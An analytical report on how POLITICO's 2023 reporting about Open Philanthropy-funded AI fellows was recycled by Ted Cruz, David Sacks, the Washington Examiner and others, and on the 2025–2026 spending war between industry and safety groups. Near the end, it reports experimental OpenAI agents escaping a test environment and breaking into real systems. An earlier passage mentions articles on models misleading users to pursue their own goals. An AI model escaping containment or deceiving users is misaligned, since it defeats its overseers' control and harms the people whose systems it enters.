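| POLITICO, October 2023 | Open Philanthropy, through Horizon |
| New York Post, March 2024, as Cruz summarised it | Dustin Moskovitz, paying "his fellows" |
| Cruz's letters to agencies, 1 July 2024 | Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, and "in effect" large AI companies |
| Cruz's press release, July 2024 | "Big Tech companies" |
| Cruz's letter to RAND, September 2024 | Open Philanthropy, "the charitable arm of these AI companies" |

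The shift from describing the fellows as backed by a foundation to describing them as backed by the AI industry began in a small way in POLITICO's own text. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quotes Tim Stretton on the AI industry inserting staff into Congress, but POLITICO added the word "industry" in brackets. That may have been a fair reading of what he meant, though it also made fellows funded by a charity appear to be the industry's own staff.

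On 8 March 2024, the New York Post published a story by Dana Kennedy headlined "Revealed: 'Effective Altruism' Movement Secretly Placing Followers at Heart of Biden's White House". According to Cruz, Kennedy reported that Moskovitz was paying fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. POLITICO had focused on Congress and had named only the Defense Department among those three. The word "secretly" is hard to reconcile with the fellows' biographies on Horizon's public website, and calling them "followers" presumes that they shared the movement's beliefs.

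In April *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, an opinion piece in The Federalist, used the funding to argue against the order. The writer objected to NIST's choice of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety at the new institute, and called it part of an "infiltration" by effective altruists. The piece also used the phrase "direct pay for play" about Moskovitz, who had met Biden after spending over $50 million to help elect him. The writer gave no example of anything Biden did in return, though a meeting with a large donor is fair to criticise. As proof of the movement's aims, the piece quoted a draft bill from the Center for AI Policy that would have let a new agency seize AI models in an emergency, but conceded that the bill was unlikely to pass.

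### What Cruz told the agencies

Biden's order had directed agencies to take more than 100 actions, and by April 2024 the White House reported that they had met every deadline so far while hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Based on these figures, Cruz suggested in the letter to the FTC (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that the explanation "may be" outside staff whom agencies had borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

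In his letters, Cruz listed four ways an agency could have coped: hire more people, pause other projects, give existing employees extra duties, or bring in fellows. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* quoted the same sentence but replaced the first three options with an ellipsis. The shortened version, in which agencies "would have had to . . . bring on AI fellows", presented one of the four options as a necessity. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* also printed the shortened version.

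The argument was weak when applied to the FTC, even in its full form. Cruz acknowledged in a footnote that the order only encouraged independent agencies like the FTC to act and set no deadlines for them.

Cruz used POLITICO mainly to support his sentence about critics with "reasonable concerns" that fellows were shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Footnote 3 to that sentence cites "How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington". The story supports the sentence, since Stretton and others had raised that concern. But they had raised it mostly about Congress, and Cruz sent no letter to any of the executive departments the story named.

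The critics in that story also wanted things that Cruz opposed. Cruz called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase" that officials used to justify policing AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whose worry about the donors Cruz had repeated, co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which has a section on protection from algorithmic discrimination.

Cruz then concluded that "large AI technology companies are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy", but his examples were two rich men. Schmidt no longer ran Google, and Moskovitz ran Asana. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic gives the claim some basis, but his charity was separate from the company, and Cruz did not show that Anthropic had any say over the fellows. The press release's phrase "Big Tech" fits even less well. Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook, but its parent company, Meta, was by then lobbying on the other side.

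AI companies had helped pay for the AAAS fellows that Bordelon described in December 2023, but the letters did not use those fellows, who worked in the Senate, as an example of corporate funding. Cruz also did not mention his own committee, Senate Commerce. Bordelon reported in his October story that the committee had taken a Horizon fellow and later hired the person full-time, but he did not report whether the job was with the Democratic or the Republican staff.

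Cruz asked each agency to list everyone working there under the personnel act or similar programmes, with their titles, duties and written agreements. He also asked how many employees had taken on AI work since October 2023. He set a deadline of 15 July and noted that earlier inquiries by committee staff had gone unanswered.

This was the soundest part of the letters. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had found in 2022 that the government's personnel office did not know how often agencies used the act. Cruz noted in his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that the foundation wanted money for 1,630 such positions and had not disclosed which organisations the people would come from. The foundation has long borrowed university scientists in this way, so most of those posts probably had nothing to do with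 Moskovitz, and a public list would have shown this.

Documents about one White House official, Benjamin Buchanan, came out in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner looked back at Cruz's letters. Jason Matheny had used the act in Biden's White House to bring in Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET, a major Open Philanthropy grantee. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan was not a Horizon fellow, so the records do not establish who paid for the people Cruz had in mind, but they do show that an outside employer can pay a salary that the government ultimately funds. Cruz's office did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

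### The letter to RAND

By September Cruz had added a different accusation. In his letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he described Biden's order as a plan to control speech and tied it to what he called the administration's censorship of social media. He cited RAND's research on misinformation and its contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. POLITICO had included none of this in its case against the donors, and Raji had feared that Congress would neglect present harms, including misinformation.

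Footnote 17, attached to the phrase about a "charitable arm", cites Bordelon's February 2024 story, "AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp up Lobbying", whose headline itself refers to billionaires, not companies. A company's charitable arm gives away the company's money, but POLITICO had reported in its October story that Moskovitz and his foundation had put money into OpenAI and Anthropic. It had described close ties between the foundation and the two companies, but had not reported that the companies owned, funded or directed the foundation.

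Other parts of the letter are better supported. Citing POLITICO and two of Open Philanthropy's grant pages, Cruz wrote that the foundation gave RAND $16 million in 2023, which is the sum of that year's two technology grants. He also found on Horizon's website that Matheny sat on its board. The October story had not mentioned this tie, which is clearly relevant because Horizon placed fellows at RAND.

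Cruz also made his own comparison, writing that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September 2023. If he is right, the overlap is stronger evidence of RAND's influence than the grants are. But the White House might have reached some of the same ideas without Alstott, and he had made his recommendations in public.

Cruz's evidence of a link to OpenAI was weaker. He cited the departure of Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND, from OpenAI's board in November 2023. She is unlikely to have been acting for the company, since she was one of the directors who removed Sam Altman that month, and a news report in Cruz's footnote was about OpenAI's response to warnings from former board members.

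Cruz gave RAND until 27 September to explain its role in drafting the order. He also asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order, or who had been paid by another organisation since January 2021. He invited people with inside knowledge to contact his office.

### Foreign influence and the end of Biden's order

After the election, Cruz turned his attention from American billionaires to Europeans. On 21 November 2024, he asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a government or organisation, to disclose it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* listed the centre's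 contacts with officials, its comments to federal agencies, and a San Francisco conference it was holding with the UK's AI Safety Institute.

The published extracts name no donor. In them, Cruz called the centre the "principal of a foreign agent" and concluded that it should register, but the duty to register falls on the agent. To establish a duty to register, he would have had to show that the centre was acting for someone else, perhaps the British government, or that its American staff were acting for the centre.

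Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. His administration said the order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, and three days later Trump signed a replacement that called for AI free from "ideological bias", according to *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025). None of the reasons quoted there concerned RAND, Open Philanthropy or salaries. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, and POLITICO had reported on a conservative effort to bring down the order in January 2024, before Kennedy's story or any of Cruz's letters. The funding argument may have helped to make the order look suspect, but opponents already had other reasons to want it repealed.

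Agencies had finished most of the work by then. The main provision left to repeal required companies building the most powerful models to share information with the government. It was in the section that RAND had helped draft.

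## The "AI doomer" influence argument in the political fights of 2025 and 2026

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

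The essay was the only evidence Sacks offered, and it suggests sincerity at least as much as strategy. He did not mention POLITICO or Open Philanthropy, and he probably needed neither. Marc Andreessen had made much the same case against big AI companies before POLITICO's series began.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said the company preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. But it had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, and had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Amodei said the law exempts companies with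 less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

If the exemption works as Amodei described, it resolves most of the complaint about startups. It does less for a challenger that grows past the threshold, though publishing a protocol should burden such a firm far less than waiting for a licence.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November Sacks widened the charge from one company to a network of donors, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He claimed that effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had spent years mapping groups that warn about AI. Weiss-Blatt attributed most of their money to a few donors, among them Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik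 Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. POLITICO had written about several of the same people, but this does not show that Sacks relied on its reporting, because anyone following the money would find them and he cited Weiss-Blatt.

Sacks cited polling as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to be much evidence of donors' influence. Comparing American opinion before and after the spending would have been a better test.

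An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential" as well as "unprecedented risks", and that the foundation supported nonpartisan work on both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected more sharply that the billionaires could hardly have caused the public's fears, since most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction. He also thought the movement was far more fragmented than Sacks claimed. Weiss-Blatt's map has hundreds of entries, including university labs and blogs, which may share a vocabulary or a donor without following a common plan.

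### Three stories in the Washington Examiner

POLITICO's influence is much clearer in the Washington Examiner's November 2025 story about Horizon, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Examiner printed Tim Stretton's remark about the AI industry inserting staff into Congress without naming POLITICO, but it kept the bracketed word "industry" that POLITICO had added. It repeated Bordelon's doubtful statement that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers fellows in Congress. It also quoted what Jason Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 about the coming executive order, a quotation it probably took from POLITICO.

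Critics in 2023 had worried about licences, but the Washington Examiner wrote about a different policy, limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. One Horizon fellow had worked in support of such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

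The newspaper had no firmer proof than Bordelon did that a fellow had changed a bill. Horizon repeated that host offices decide what fellows do, and a person close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of both export controls and effective altruism. By the newspaper's count, nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones, which is hard to reconcile with later descriptions of a left-wing operation.

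The second story, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, was about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, TIME and NBC News and pays their salaries. Tarbell's largest donor was Open Philanthropy. The Examiner reviewed what Tarbell's 2025 fellows had published and concluded that they were amplifying their funders' worries. None of this evidence obviously came from POLITICO.

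The review only partly supports that conclusion. A few fellows wrote about AI models that mislead users to pursue their own goals, which is close to what the donors fear. But many of the articles dealt with self-harm, deepfakes, biased models or data centres' energy use. Deborah Raji had accused the same donors of distracting from such harms. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said neither the centre nor its donors had any control over articles, and the newspaper gave no example of interference. Still, the programme had grown from seven fellows to sixteen while newsrooms were cutting jobs, and an editor short of money may find it hard to turn down a free reporter on AI.

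The Washington Examiner had better material for its April 2026 story on Matheny and Benjamin Buchanan, because it had obtained personnel records under the Freedom of Information Act. It quoted Ted Cruz's letters, which drew on POLITICO, but the records were new. The newspaper pointed out that Moskovitz had funded Buchanan's think tank and invested in Anthropic, that Buchanan had then helped restrict chip exports to China, and that Anthropic had urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions.

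All of this could be true even if Anthropic had no hand in the policy. Anthropic sent its letter to the administration in 2025, about four years after Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. The newspaper itself cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

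### Moskovitz's shares

The Washington Examiner also reported that in 2025 Moskovitz had transferred his Anthropic stake, then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Critics soon used the transfer against him. In a September 2026 post on X, Bass (2026) put the stake at more than $7.7 billion, said it made up most of the portfolio of Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures foundation, and called for a congressional investigation.

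Bass mainly criticized METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Amodei had proposed it as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models, and Bass argued that it could not be independent if its funders' wealth rose and fell with Anthropic's. The valuation is Bass's own, but the worry is reasonable because the transfer gave a foundation that funds AI safety work a large stake in one AI company. But Bass overstated the case by writing that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll". A grant from a foundation that owns shares in a company is not a salary from the company, and Bass did not show that METR had softened any finding.

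### Leading the Future against Alex Bores

In August 2025, investors and executives on the other side started their own campaign organisation, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Its initial backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that it would spend $100 million, take Sacks's position on regulation and support friendly candidates in both parties.

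Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, made their own version of the influence argument, describing "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and presenting their network as a counter to it, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. They did not cite reporting by POLITICO or anyone else. Their methods came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC network, Fairshake, also employed Vlasto as a spokesperson.

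Leading the Future had only part of the $100 million at first. Its *FEC Form 3X* (2026), a filing with the Federal Election Commission, lists receipts of $50.1 million for August to December 2025. Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

POLITICO profiled Moffatt and Vlasto in July 2026 and placed them "at the helm of the Death Star", language at least as unflattering as anything it had written about Horizon. According to the profile's opening, which a forum user reposted under the title *Big Money Moves to Block AI Regulations*, Andreessen and Brockman each gave $25 million. The figure for Andreessen may combine his and his business partner's gifts or include later ones.

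Build American AI, the network's nonprofit affiliate, does not have to name its donors. It began with a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rules in place of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Andreessen, who funded the network, had dismissed AI safety as astroturf, but Build American AI itself paid to recruit supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help America "beat China" by leaving their contact details, and that it then claimed at least 500,000 supporters.

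It also paid social media influencers who did not disclose the funding, according to a WIRED investigation publicised in May by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of the industry. *Vets for AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reported that Max Rose, a top adviser to Leading the Future, had defended the industry on television and in opinion columns as a representative of the veterans' group VoteVets, without mention of his other role.

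Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Moffatt and Vlasto accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would handcuff the whole country. The network spent more than $8 million against him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*. Groups supporting Bores, some with Anthropic money, spent more.

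Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Lasher. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that Bores told supporters "some of the most powerful people on the planet" had wanted to make an example of him. With so much money on both sides, his defeat is weak evidence that either campaign changed many votes.

### Which side spent more

The best comparison comes from Fortune (2026), which used Transformer's count of federal filings and covers super PAC spending on the 2026 elections up to late June. The figures for money raised are the groups' own, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

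| | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC spending to late June 2026 | $22 million | nearly $28 million |
| Raised by the main network | over $140 million by mid-April | over $80 million by 30 June |

The safety side had spent more by the summer, much of it on Bores, while the industry side had far more left for the general election. Public First Action, the main safety group, had raised $20 million of its money from Anthropic. The table leaves out companies' ordinary lobbying, as well as the fellowships and research grants that POLITICO wrote about in 2023.

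Neither side discloses all its donors. Public First Action is a nonprofit that can keep its donors' names private, and it passes money to its own super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argued that this hides more than the arrangement used by Leading the Future, the industry network, which spends on elections mainly through committees that must name their donors. Transformer has some credibility here because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That tie is also a reason to have the spending figures checked independently.

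### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

A much larger number circulated in 2026. The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative nonprofit, claimed in *The $43 Billion Machine* that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic had already deployed $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The group wanted "aggressive federal preemption", meaning that Congress should override state AI laws, and scrutiny of fellowships and of groups that pass on other people's donations.

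Most of the $5.9 billion is probably not AI money. About two-thirds of it, $3.9 billion, is Coefficient Giving's grants. That is nearly everything the foundation had given to any cause, so the count treats grants for work such as global health as part of the AI safety lobby's power. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* article puts the foundation's total by June 2025 at a little over $4 billion, spread across global health, scientific research, pandemic preparedness, farm animal welfare and AI. The Next Web reported that about half of its expected $2 billion in giving for 2026 was due to go to global health charities.

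The pledges are even harder to interpret. They appear to rest largely on a promise by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so the sum depends on the company's share price, and the founders have yet to choose most of the recipients. Some of the money will surely go to AI policy. But Coefficient Giving, which expects to handle part of it, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, is already a major funder of public health and animal welfare.

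The claim was even looser in the group's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, where Buzzetti wrote that the organisations had spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". According to the summary, political giving was $611 million, about a tenth as much, and 99.8 percent of it went to Democrats. In the press release, that percentage instead describes donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees.

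The summary names no funder for the report. The Bull Moose Project is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, like Build American AI and Public First Action, and can keep its donors private, so the public cannot tell whether AI investors paid for any of this. The group has criticized Google in other work, which makes it an odd choice to speak for the whole tech industry. It also complained about fellows in Senate offices and the departments of War, Homeland Security and State. These placements closely match those in POLITICO's October 2023 story, but the summary doesn't cite POLITICO, and the list could have come from Horizon's own website.

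### The attacks of September 2026

Sacks had left his White House post by June 2026, but the administration's hostility continued. In mid-September the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and one of his deputies, Emil Michael, who called its ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini described these attacks as a way to discredit concern about AI before it led to legislation.

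The quoted officials attacked a philosophy and offered no evidence about grants or fellows, so little of what they said can be traced to POLITICO. The Pentagon also had its own dispute with Anthropic. It had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued in response.

The timing was also partly due to Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with human survival. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had belonged to an organised group of "doomers" before joining any AI company and had timed his announcement with their help. Goertzel, himself an AI researcher, still thought that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

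Critics of the administration said the attacks distracted from wide public concern. Nolan and Forlini cited a POLITICO poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll is evidence against the view that only a small group holds this fear, although Sacks could answer that the donors' propaganda had spread it. It also weakens Adelstein's reply of the year before, since the public now seemed to share the billionaires' worry after all. But people had other reasons to be afraid by then. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were both warning loudly about AI that month, and Moskovitz's grants are unlikely to explain the opinions of Altman's company.

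On 29 October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its account begins in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into real systems. Within a week, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

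Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, investigated the two nonprofits that helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, a leader of one of them, had kept an account on the effective altruists' forum since 2015 and had worked for a philanthropy that took money from Bankman-Fried's fund. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler had donated to a super PAC that Anthropic's money supports. This original research shows fairly well that the organisers moved in effective altruist circles. But people who have worried about AI for a decade would be quick to write a letter after such an incident, and Wang produced no message or witness showing a plan that predated the incident.

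The argument is weakest on Congress. Wang noted that Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who each introduced AI bills two days after the disclosure, had taken donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so the money must have come from employees or a company PAC. Bordelon had also cited the same two lawmakers in May 2024 as evidence that the industry's campaign against strict rules was working, and an AI break-in is a simpler explanation for a change of mind than a campaign contribution.

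### Critics who want stricter rules

Some people who fear AI also object to the ties between effective altruism and Anthropic, but they want more restraint on AI companies. Émile Torres, whom Bordelon had quoted in 2023, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's coming public share sale would send billions of dollars to effective altruism. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called the company "basically an EA organization". Anthropic's leaders would dispute that, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from the movement, but it reports that Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, now works at the company.

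In October POLITICO published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates complained that it was too weak. This public dispute over how strict the law should be does not fit well with the earlier claim by Sacks and the Bull Moose Project that Anthropic and the safety movement were parts of a single operation.

Williams (2026) took the complaint further in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers on 19 November. Williams argued that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead. The magazine had also published a warning from Dan Hendrycks that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, one of the Open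 Philanthropy grantees on Bordelon's original list.
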